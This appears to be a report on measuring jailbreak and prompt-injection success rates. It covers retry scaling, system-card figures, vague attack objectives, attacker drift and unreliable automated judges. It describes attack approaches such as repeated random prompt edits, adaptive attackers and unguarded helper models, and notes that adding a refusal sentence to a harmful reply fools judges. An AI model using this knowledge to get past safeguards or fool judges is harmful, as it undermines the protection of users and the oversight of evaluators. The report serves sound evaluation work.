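CAISI measured how much retrying helps attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting the user's files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each attack. If every attack had had a 57% chance each time, 25 attempts would have brought the rate to practically 100%, so some attacks must have had very little chance of succeeding on any attempt.

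Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern over a longer range. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of strong injection attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last column gives the success rates the formula would predict if every attack had the same chance of succeeding.

| Attempts | Measured rate | Rate if all chances were equal |
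|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction that assumes every case has an equal chance of success is only a few percentage points too high at ten attempts. By a hundred attempts, it is too inaccurate to be useful, because the easy cases have already succeeded and most of the remaining ones are hard.

Hughes and colleagues studied this growth in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), using an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again. The success rate rose with the number of tries along a regular curve, but how steeply it rose varied with the attack, the target and the judge. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a curve of this kind from a simple assumption. They assumed that the objectives' success probabilities follow a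 beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over that distribution gives the share of objectives still unreached after N tries. For large N, this is approximately:

share unreached ≈ c ÷ N^α, where c = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The important number is α, which is small when many objectives have almost no chance of success. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many tries reduces the unreached share by 60%. But with model A, the unreached share falls from 82% after ten tries to 13% after a hundred, and is practically zero after a thousand.

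A tester can estimate α from a modest number of tries, n, and project the result to a larger number, N:

share unreached after N ≈ share unreached after n × (n ÷ N)^α

Feng and colleagues checked this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates each request's p from its own 100 tries, had an average error of 12 points. It underestimated the rate in nearly every case because it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as if it could never succeed.

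An estimate of α applies only to one combination of attack, target, judge and set of objectives. The beta distribution gives every objective some chance of success, so the projected rate approaches 100% as the number of tries grows, which would be badly wrong for model B. The formula also assumes independent tries, so it doesn't describe an attacker that revises its messages.

Attacks improve at different rates with extra tries, so a ranking based only on single-try success rates may not hold for an attacker who can try more often. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack strings, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. ADV-LLM did better on a single try, but random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

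### What developers report

Developers now publish many of these rates in *system cards*, which describe a new model and its safety tests. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports prompt-injection results in two ways.

The first set of results comes from a newer version of Gray Swan's benchmark, which has 1,804 stored attacks from public competitions and covers 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds within one, ten and fifteen attempts.

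| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

This is a fixed set of attacks scored with a best-of-K rate, so large values of K aren't limited to live attackers. Most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53% by the fifteenth attempt. Fable 5.1's lead over them is far too large to be luck, but its exact rate is uncertain because it is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs.

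For coding agents, Anthropic used Shade, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic counts these results both by attempt and by scenario, with and without *probes*, which scan incoming material for injected instructions. These are the results for three models with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
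|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is about three and a half times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when measured by attempts, but the two are close when measured by scenarios. The unit also changes how useful the probes look. They prevented 78% of the successful attempts against Fable 5.1 but only 42% of the successful scenarios, because an attacker with 200 tries can often succeed even if most of them fail.

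The budget of 200 attempts doesn't include Shade's earlier training, in which Gray Swan used these same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually can't practise on the system they will attack, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

Two cards aren't necessarily comparable even if they use the same K. VentureBeat reports that, in Claude Opus 4.6's February 2026 card, attacks in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's coding agents became so much more vulnerable by September, and a stronger attacker or harder scenarios would better explain the change.

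OpenAI's published rates mostly count attempts or requests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card. About 0.05% of the direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The average attack success rate was 3.77% in tests that hid instructions in material an agent reads. Both figures are shares of attempts, so they are best compared with Anthropic's attempt column, although the attackers and scenarios differ.

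OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but how much it helps against a persistent attacker depends on which requests make up the other 8.5%. If every jailbreak had an 8.5% chance of working on each try, an attacker would have an even chance of success within eight tries. If the same few jailbreaks always worked and the rest never did, retrying a failed one would gain nothing.

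Anthropic has published more system cards with prompt-injection tests, including one for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. According to the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model is similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation. A claim like this needs to hold at every number of tries, K, because the ranking of two models can reverse as K grows.

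### A curve instead of a single rate

A tester can avoid choosing one K by publishing a curve of the success rate at every K up to the largest tested. Readers can then look up the K that fits the attacker they are worried about. A thief with one stolen password may get one try before the account is locked. By contrast, Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. Each recipient's agent is then a separate try. If the tries are independent, an attack that works one time in a thousand has about a 63% chance of working at least once.

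Drawing the curve needn't require any extra tests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) calculates every point from one stored set of attempts. Suppose a tester has stored M attempts at an objective, of which k succeeded. If someone drew N of these at random, the chance of drawing at least one success would be:

1 − (ways to choose N attempts from the M − k failures) ÷ (ways to choose N attempts from all M)

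If two of an objective's 100 stored attempts succeeded, a random sample of ten would include at least one success 19% of the time. Averaging this probability over the objectives gives the best-of-ten rate, and repeating the calculation for other values of N gives the rest of the best-of-N curve.

The calculation works for any stored attempts, but the result describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. If a tester sends the same prompt a hundred times to a model that always picks its most likely next word, every reply will be the same, and the last ninety-nine attempts add no information. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking for this by counting the distinct replies for each objective and dividing by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every reply was different.

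Shuffling doesn't make sense for a live search such as PAIR or TAP, because the order of the messages matters. The tester can instead record how many queries it took to first achieve each objective, then plot the share of objectives achieved against the number of queries.

A curve can be summarised by the number of queries an attacker typically needs. For k successes in M independent attempts, *Depth, Not Breadth* estimates the expected position of the first success as (M + 1) ÷ (k + 1), which is about 34 for two successes in 100, and reports the median over objectives. Feng and colleagues instead use the number of tries needed to reach 95% of the objectives. Against Llama 3.1 8B, random text changes needed 484 tries, and Feng and colleagues had predicted 466 from the first 200.

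Counting queries ignores differences in their cost. A query that involves a long conversation or a powerful attacker model costs more than a random edit. If each try costs the same and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is the cost per try divided by p. An attack that costs one cent per try and works 2% of the time averages 50 cents per success, while one that costs a dollar per try and works 20% of the time averages five dollars. Someone who can retry freely would choose the first attack, even though the second is ten times as likely to succeed on a single try.

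### Objectives that the attacker never reached

*Depth, Not Breadth* calculates its median only over objectives with at least one success, so a model can appear easier to attack after it has become safer. Suppose an attacker needs 2, 10 and 90 queries to reach three objectives, which gives a median of 10. If the developer then fixes the weakness behind the hardest objective and the attacker can no longer reach it, the median of the remaining two falls to 6.

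Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They record that each of these patients survived for at least the length of the study, rather than dropping them or assuming they will never die. A tester can likewise record an unreached objective as needing "more than 100 queries" if the budget was 100. In the example, the three values become 2, 10 and more than 100, and the median stays at 10. If the attacker reaches fewer than half of the objectives, the median is "more than 100".

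An unreached objective also shouldn't count as impossible. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 3% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. In September, OpenAI added a related caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

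### Many attempts at a few objectives

Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. Some scenarios are much easier than others, so attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Nine of the 40 scenarios had no successes, which almost certainly wouldn't have happened if all 8,000 attempts had been equally likely to succeed. The margin of error for Fable 5.1's rate of 9.26% is therefore larger than the 0.6 percentage points or so it would be if the attempts were independent.

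Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering reduces the useful size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (attempts per objective − 1) × correlation between attempts at the same objective

Anthropic's table doesn't include this correlation, but a modest value of 0.1 would give a design effect of about 21. The 8,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 380 independent attempts, and the margin of error would grow to about 3 points. If every scenario either always succeeded or always failed, they would be equivalent to 40 independent attempts, with a margin of about 9 points.

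Live searches add another kind of dependence, because the attacker writes each message in response to the previous refusal. More attempts per scenario give a better estimate of the model's vulnerability there, but only more scenarios can show how it would do in others. Testers should therefore calculate a realistic margin of error from the differences between scenarios, treating all 200 attempts at each one as a single observation.

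## What goes wrong when the objective is loosely specified?

These calculations assume that people agree on which attempts succeeded. Agreement is easy when the objective is to get a discount code, which either appears in the reply or doesn't. It is much harder when the objective is to get the model to write misinformation, because someone has to decide what counts as misinformation and how convincing it has to be.

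A fixed prompt gives every target the same wording, so even a vague prompt is equally vague for all of them. In a live search, the attacker model first interprets the objective and writes a message based on it. The target responds to that message, usually without seeing the objective, and may interpret the message differently than the attacker did. The judge then scores the reply against its own interpretation of the objective. If these interpretations differ, the attack success rate partly measures the mismatch between them.

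*AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of examples of AI agents hijacked by injected instructions, shows how freely a model can interpret the goals it is given. *AgentDrift* used a model to generate attacks for several families of goal, including data theft, direct harm and corrupted reasoning. Sending something to an outsider is typical of data theft and should be rare in the other families. Yet an outside recipient appeared in 57% of the data-theft examples and in 47% to 54% of those in each of five other families. The model kept turning different goals into the same attack, so a tester using an attacker like this could believe that a test covered six kinds of objective when much of it covered only one.

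### Borrowed definitions of harm

Few researchers write a definition of harm themselves. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, searched the proceedings of major conferences in June 2025 and reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left the decision to an existing model that served as the judge. (Some papers combined approaches, so these groups overlap.)

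Borrowing a definition can make results easier to compare, but it becomes a problem when the definition is hidden inside a tool. Ten of the papers used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and so adopted whatever Meta had trained it to treat as unsafe. One judge prompt from these papers tells a language model only to rate how harmful a text is from 1 to 5. The prompt doesn't include the attacker's request, so the judge can't assess whether the reply fulfilled it.

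### Eight judges, the same replies

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by scoring the same replies with different judges. They attacked two of Meta's older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, with attack strings computed by Zou and colleagues' method. Testing all 520 AdvBench requests on both models gave 1,040 replies. The first author labelled every reply by hand under a written rule, without seeing any other verdict, and found 48 successes.

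Eight judges from the reviewed papers then scored the same replies. One was a search for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were prompts given to GPT-4o, two of which listed criteria for harm. The last two columns of the table cover both models together.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Labelled successes missed | Other replies counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
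| Refusal-phrase search | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

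The success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, and even a rate that looks right can be right by accident. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale counted the same number of successes as the human, but the human had not counted a third of those replies as successes.

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, or 89%, but 918 of those were replies they all rejected. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human labelled as successes.

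The choice of judge even changed which model looked more vulnerable. Llama 2's rate was more than twice Llama 3's under the HarmBench classifier, but less than half of it under OpenAI Moderation. The two models differed little under the human labels, and were within a percentage point of each other under the other six judges. Only the OpenAI gap was still statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, so chance could explain some of the reversal.

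However, they also traced where each gap came from. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. If it had counted those 14, its rate would have been 4.6% and the gap would have disappeared. OpenAI Moderation counted 34 replies from Llama 3 that the human hadn't, and 32 of them contained refusal phrases. Most were answers to requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool checks only the reply, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Without those 32, its rate would have been 1.5%.

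The HarmBench classifier's gap therefore seems to come mostly from a difference in how successful misinformation is defined, which a clearer specification could settle. The OpenAI gap comes mostly from mistakes, such as counting a refusal to help with a bomb as a success, which would be wrong under any definition of harm.

Large differences between attacks remained when the judge changed. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the model's internals, and every judge gave it a success rate between 66% and 97%, far higher than for the attack strings. A loose criterion distorts results most when success is rare and the differences between attacks are small, as is often the case in tests of well-defended models.

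The human labels also have limits. They come from one person, who wrote the rule after a pilot round. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth, and found that applying the rule depended on what the annotator could check. A programmer can tell whether code would work but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The test used English requests from a single list and two old models, so the exact range of rates may not carry over to other tests.

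### Compliance and consequence

Wan and colleagues open with an example in which a model is asked to write fake news. It produces a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse. A person might well judge the output harmless.

They distinguish two questions a judge could answer. *Instruction compliance* is whether the model did what the request asked, and *harmful consequence* is whether its output could cause harm. The pizza headline more or less complies but is harmless. Conversely, if a customer asks our shop assistant for the staff discount code, and the assistant refuses but reveals another customer's address, the reply is harmful even though the attacker didn't get the code.

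In one real case, Llama 3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it, but for violence. A tester who looked only at the totals would have counted the story as successful misinformation.

In the human labels, the weight given to each of the two questions depends on how serious the request is. For weapons, hacking and serious violence, agreeing and providing steps is enough, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, defamation and insults, the content must plausibly be able to cause harm, so obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction don't count. The model still has to attempt what was requested. When one model agreed to a bomb-making request but supplied a sauce recipe, the annotator labelled it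 a failure.

This rule seems reasonable, but it combines two different quantities in one rate. For the most serious requests, the rate measures how willing the model is to help, so a newer model that gives working instructions scores no worse than an older one that gave nonsense. For milder requests, the rate also depends on how good the output is.

### One objective, three verdicts

Suppose the attacker objective is to get the target to write misinformation about an election. After some back and forth, the target writes a short, believable article claiming that polling stations in a small town closed two hours early at the last council election. Above the article it puts a line saying that the story is fictional. Here are three success criteria that a tester might have had in mind:

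| Success criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The target writes the article that the attacker requested | Success | The article is there |
| The reply, exactly as written, would mislead an ordinary reader | Failure | The first line says that the story is fictional |
| The reply makes a false claim about a real election | Undecided | The judge would have to find out when the polls closed |

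With fifty objectives like this one and fifty replies like that one, the attack success rate could be 100%, 0% or impossible to calculate. In practice, a judge that has to answer yes or no will probably give an answer even in the third case. A language model that can't look up the polling hours will guess, so it will in effect score replies on whether the claim sounds false.

The failure in the second row is also debatable, because anyone could delete the line about fiction before publishing the article. A tester who worries about that should write the criterion to judge the article without that line, and the attempt would then count as a success again.

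A criterion can also be very strict. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes safeguards that people attacked for more than 1,700 hours. None found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack that got detailed answers to nine out of ten questions would not count. This criterion makes sense if the concern is someone who needs many answers to build a weapon, but the result does not mean that nobody got a harmful answer.

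### When the attacker loses the objective

TAP's off-topic check is meant to prevent drift, in which the objective changes in the middle of a test. If the attacker rewords a refused request until the request is harmless, the answer will be harmless too, but a judge that compares the reply with the latest message will still record a success.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tried 392 replies per request, show in *GuidedBench* how easily judges are fooled by replies that miss the objective. They ran ten jailbreak methods against five models and identified several kinds of failed reply that might fool a judge. Some only restate the request in other words. In others, the target misunderstands the request and answers a different one, for example by explaining how to dismantle illegal bombs instead of how to make them. One jailbreak method changed the request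 so much that the replies often had little to do with the original goal.

The table gives the false-positive rates of five judges on these two kinds of reply. GuidedEval is the judge that Huang and colleagues designed.

| Judge | Reply restates the request | Reply answers a different request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase search | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| HarmBench | 63.6% | 22.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 16.5% | 38.8% |
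| PAIR's judge | 16.5% | 11.8% |
| GuidedEval | 5.2% | 7.1% |

These figures are approximate, because a language model classified the replies and a few of them contained some harmful information. But the differences are large. Searching for refusal phrases clearly won't work here, because a target that has misunderstood the question has no reason to refuse it.

Drift can also make a target look safer than it is. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a large attacker model on single-message examples and then used it in long conversations. In preliminary runs, the attacker began to abandon its objective and copy the target's helpful tone after about 15 turns. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. A judge would record every one of those turns as an attack that the target had resisted, although a 30-turn test with this attacker would contain only about 15 turns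 of attack.

Owiredu-Ashley didn't measure how often this happened. For the main experiment, a pilot with only 15 conversations, Owiredu-Ashley set a limit of ten turns and instructed the attacker not to compliment the target or mirror its tone. The likely cause is that the attacker was trained on single messages but tested in conversations, so attackers trained on whole conversations may drift less.

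### Keeping to the original objective

The simplest remedy is to give the final judge the original objective and have it ignore whatever the attacker ended up asking for. In *ADVERSA*, each judge saw the objective and the target's latest reply, but none of the earlier replies. A judge with this information can reject a harmless answer to a reworded request, but it could miss an attacker that collects what it needs in pieces, since no single reply would contain enough to count. A judge that reads the whole conversation and scores it against the original objective avoids both problems.

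Developers can also build the check into an attacker's training. *SEMA* (2026) rewards its attacker based on the target's final answer, which a model scores on how well it matches the original request, how risky it is and how detailed it is. An attacker that drifts to an easier question gets a smaller reward, even if the target's answer is long and detailed.

Another remedy is to compare the target's reply with an unguarded model's answer to the original request, which gives the judge a concrete example instead of an abstract idea of harm. But if the unguarded model knows little about a topic, its answer will be useless, and an equally useless reply from the target could pass as a success. Testers can avoid this by dropping objectives on which the unguarded answer is poor. They also need access to an unguarded version, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model.

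### Guidelines for each objective

Huang and colleagues took a more laborious route and wrote a separate marking guide for each objective. They reviewed 37 jailbreak papers, found that the usual judges lacked criteria for individual cases, and put together a set of 200 harmful questions. For each one, they listed what an answer would have to contain to be of use to an attacker. The items are either *entities*, such as particular materials or targets, or *actions*, meaning steps to carry out. A guideline has 4.3 items on average, and six specialists reviewed them all. The judge only has to check which items appear in the reply:

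score = items found in the reply ÷ items in the guideline

In our shop, a vague criterion such as "the assistant gave away something useful about the code" could become a guideline with four items: the code's length, its first few characters, the date it changes and the name of someone who can issue it. Two judges are much less likely to disagree about whether a reply contains a date than about whether it was useful.

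Writing a guideline also exposes objectives that are too vague to judge. Huang and colleagues rejected questions such as how to use malware to extract sensitive information, because they didn't specify details like the malware or the information. They started with 1,823 questions from six existing lists, kept 200, and rewrote most of those.

The guidelines made judges agree much more closely. When three language models scored the same replies, the variance between their scores was 0.0077 with the guidelines, compared with 0.043 to 0.045 for the judges from PAIR, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, a reduction of about 82%. Huang and colleagues report reductions of 76% to 88%, based on comparisons with separate parts of StrongREJECT's score.

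Some of this improvement is only arithmetic. Suppose one of three judges calls a reply a success and the other two call it a failure. Their scores are 1, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.22. If the same judges use a guideline with four items and disagree about one item, their scores are 0.25, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.014. Each case has one disagreement, but the second variance is a sixteenth of the first. A comparison with human labels is easier to interpret. Two experts labelled 700 replies and agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. One of the judge models, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with them 97.1% and 94.9% of the time. The judge therefore agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but this comparison does not show how much the guidelines contributed.

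Earlier work reported success rates above 90% for some of the methods, but the best method averaged about 30% on GuidedBench. These figures aren't directly comparable because GuidedBench averages the share of items found, so a method could score 30% without fully reaching a single objective. The questions were also different, and the judge scored only the first 512 tokens of each reply.

PAIR scored 14.7% and TAP 8.9% on GPT-4 Turbo, although TAP had done far better than PAIR on the same model in a test by TAP's developers. The different questions and attack settings are more likely explanations than the guidelines, because the language-model judges ranked the methods in broadly the same order when they scored the same replies.

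Stricter guidelines can raise a score as well as lower it. Huang and colleagues found that other judges sometimes marked PAIR's successful attacks as failures because the replies included safety disclaimers. A judge that checks for particular items can ignore the disclaimers and count what the target provided.

The main drawback of the guidelines is that their writers have to know in advance what a successful answer looks like. An answer that reaches the objective by a route they hadn't thought of would score badly. This matters more for a live search than for a fixed list, because a live search is partly meant to find routes nobody has thought of. If the objective is a change in the test environment, a state check avoids the problem because it accepts any route. The guidelines are also sensitive because they describe successful answers, and Huang and colleagues restrict access to them.

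### Who has to do the work?

Accepting any route can cause its own problems, as a dispute over Anthropic's 2026 cyber tests shows. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the case. Anthropic invited outside experts to try to get its guarded models to carry out cyberattacks in a simulated environment. Six tasks and four model set-ups made 24 combinations. The experts tried 22 and reported success in 11.

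Anthropic then reviewed the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run the attack code. Anthropic's strict definition requires the guarded target to complete every step of the attack itself. The experts' success rate was therefore 50% by their own count and 9% by Anthropic's. The definition also affects how the experts compare with Anvil, Anthropic's automated attacker, which 凤凰网 reports succeeded in all 24 combinations.

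Both counts are defensible. Anthropic wanted to know whether its safeguards would stop the target from carrying out an attack, and an attack by another model is poor evidence about that. Similarly, the GRPO attacker got no credit in training when it seemed to have written the forbidden answer itself. But real attackers can use as many models as they like. If a guarded model supplies the one step that an unguarded helper can't manage, its safeguards have failed in a way that matters, and the strict definition doesn't count that failure.

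A control run could separate these cases. The testers would give the helper model the same task, experts and budget, but no access to the target. If the helper still succeeds, the original success is not evidence about the target's safeguards. If it succeeds only with the target's help, the target contributed something, and the testers can examine what.

When the experts learned the rule also matters. People who think a helper model is allowed have no reason to spend hours looking for a way to do without one, so disqualifying their nine successes afterwards could underestimate what they would have achieved under the strict definition. In a separate document on jailbreaks, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing their severity. Without one, testers have to decide before the attack begins which steps the target must perform and what outside help the attacker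 may use.

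## How reliable is the judge that decides whether the objective was reached?

A single test can produce thousands of replies, and each must be judged against the testers' criterion for success. Most published attack success rates therefore come from an automated judge. The judge can misapply the criterion even when everyone agrees on it, and a larger test doesn't remove that kind of error.

### Five kinds of judge

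The simplest judge is a program that looks for set phrases, usually refusals. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that a reply can avoid all these phrases and still be useless to the attacker. Other programs look for signs of compliance, such as the start of a numbered list. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which pattern matching marked many replies as successful jailbreaks, but most of them were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase.

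A *trained classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples solely to judge replies. Some classifiers check for harmful content in general, rather than whether the reply answers the request. The HarmBench classifier takes both the reply and a description of the forbidden behaviour as input, and classifies whether the reply is an example of that behaviour.

A *prompted language model* is a general-purpose model that receives the request, the reply and instructions for scoring. With the simplest instructions, it gives one overall verdict. StrongREJECT's judge first checks whether the target refused and, if it didn't, rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES, a newer judge, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

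Researchers check other judges mostly against human labels, but people make mistakes too. Rahman and colleagues had two cybersecurity PhD students label the same conversations. The students' agreement on whether a violation had occurred was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

State checks avoid many of these problems because they don't depend on the wording of the reply, but they only work when the objective leaves a trace that a program can find.

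### How judge errors change the success rate

Suppose attacks really succeed on a share *a* of attempts. The rate that testers can expect to report is the sum of the real successes that the judge recognises, at its true-positive rate (TPR), and the failures that it wrongly accepts, at its false-positive rate (FPR):

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

When real successes are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. *Agentic Security* estimates that the pattern-matching judges in most red-teaming tools have a TPR of about 0.9 and an FPR of about 0.3 against modern models. If 5% of attacks really succeed, such a judge marks 33% as successful, and its *precision*, the share of those that are real successes, is only 14%. If half the attacks succeed, its precision is 75%. A precision measured in one test therefore may not apply to another, even if the judge's error rates stay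 the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems that look different because the judge makes different mistakes on each. The error rates in the table follow from the other figures in their example.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
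| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge more readily counts its replies as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models, in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

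a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval. Testers estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of replies.

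The correction fails when the judge can barely tell successes from failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it assuming that the TPR and FPR differ, because the formula divides by their difference. If that difference is only 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

Correcting the reported success rate for the judge's errors can also give a negative result. This happens, for example, if the judge's estimated false positive rate is 5% and it reports a success rate of 3%. Either the estimated false positive rate is wrong for this test or the true success rate is too low to measure with this judge. This is a particular problem for well-defended models, because attack success rates against them are often this low.

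*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every model assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. If testers used system A's error rates to correct system B's result, they would get 73% instead of 50%. A method called PPI++ avoids this assumption by using human labels for the model under test, so each new model needs new labels.

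Rahman and colleagues made a mistake when they corrected their success rate for the judge's errors. They checked the judge on 279 human-labelled conversations and settled on a false positive rate of 12% and a true positive rate of 85%. They then corrected their average success rate from 70.6% to about 70%. But (0.706 − 0.12) ÷ (0.85 − 0.12) is 0.80, so their corrected rate was ten points too low. Even 80% is doubtful, because they measured the judge's errors in detecting any violation, while their success rate counts only severe ones.

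### Four measurements from 2026

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The last column is calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Judge | Precision | True-positive rate | Success rate on these replies |
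|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier found nearly all the real successes but also labeled about 16% of the failures as successes. The three language models were usually right when they labeled an attempt a success, but they missed between a third and 95% of the real successes. Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the classifier, lowering its rate from 53% to 44%, but it leaves Qwen2.5-7B's rate at about 8% because precision doesn't account for missed successes.

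Gao also added harmless text to replies that each judge had correctly accepted as harmful, without changing the harmful part. For the language model judges, at least one of four such additions reversed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with only 3.4% for the classifier. A refusal sentence at the start was enough to reverse 39% to 88% of the language models' verdicts. These judges would therefore make a target that apologises and then complies look much safer than it is. The classifier was also vulnerable to an attack that used its internal weights, which reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

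In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected 6,642 human labels. They then used four judges from the literature to score a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges were right only a little more than half the time.

Judges could be right more than half the time in an ordinary test, because Schwinn and colleagues used a harder set of replies. To save on labelling, they labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. A judge that correctly rejects 900 plain refusals and guesses on 100 difficult replies would be right about 95% of the time overall, but only about 50% of the time on the difficult ones. Those difficult replies still matter a lot, because many of the claimed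 successes come from them. Since the study left out replies that the StrongREJECT judge hadn't flagged, it also can't show how many real successes that judge missed.

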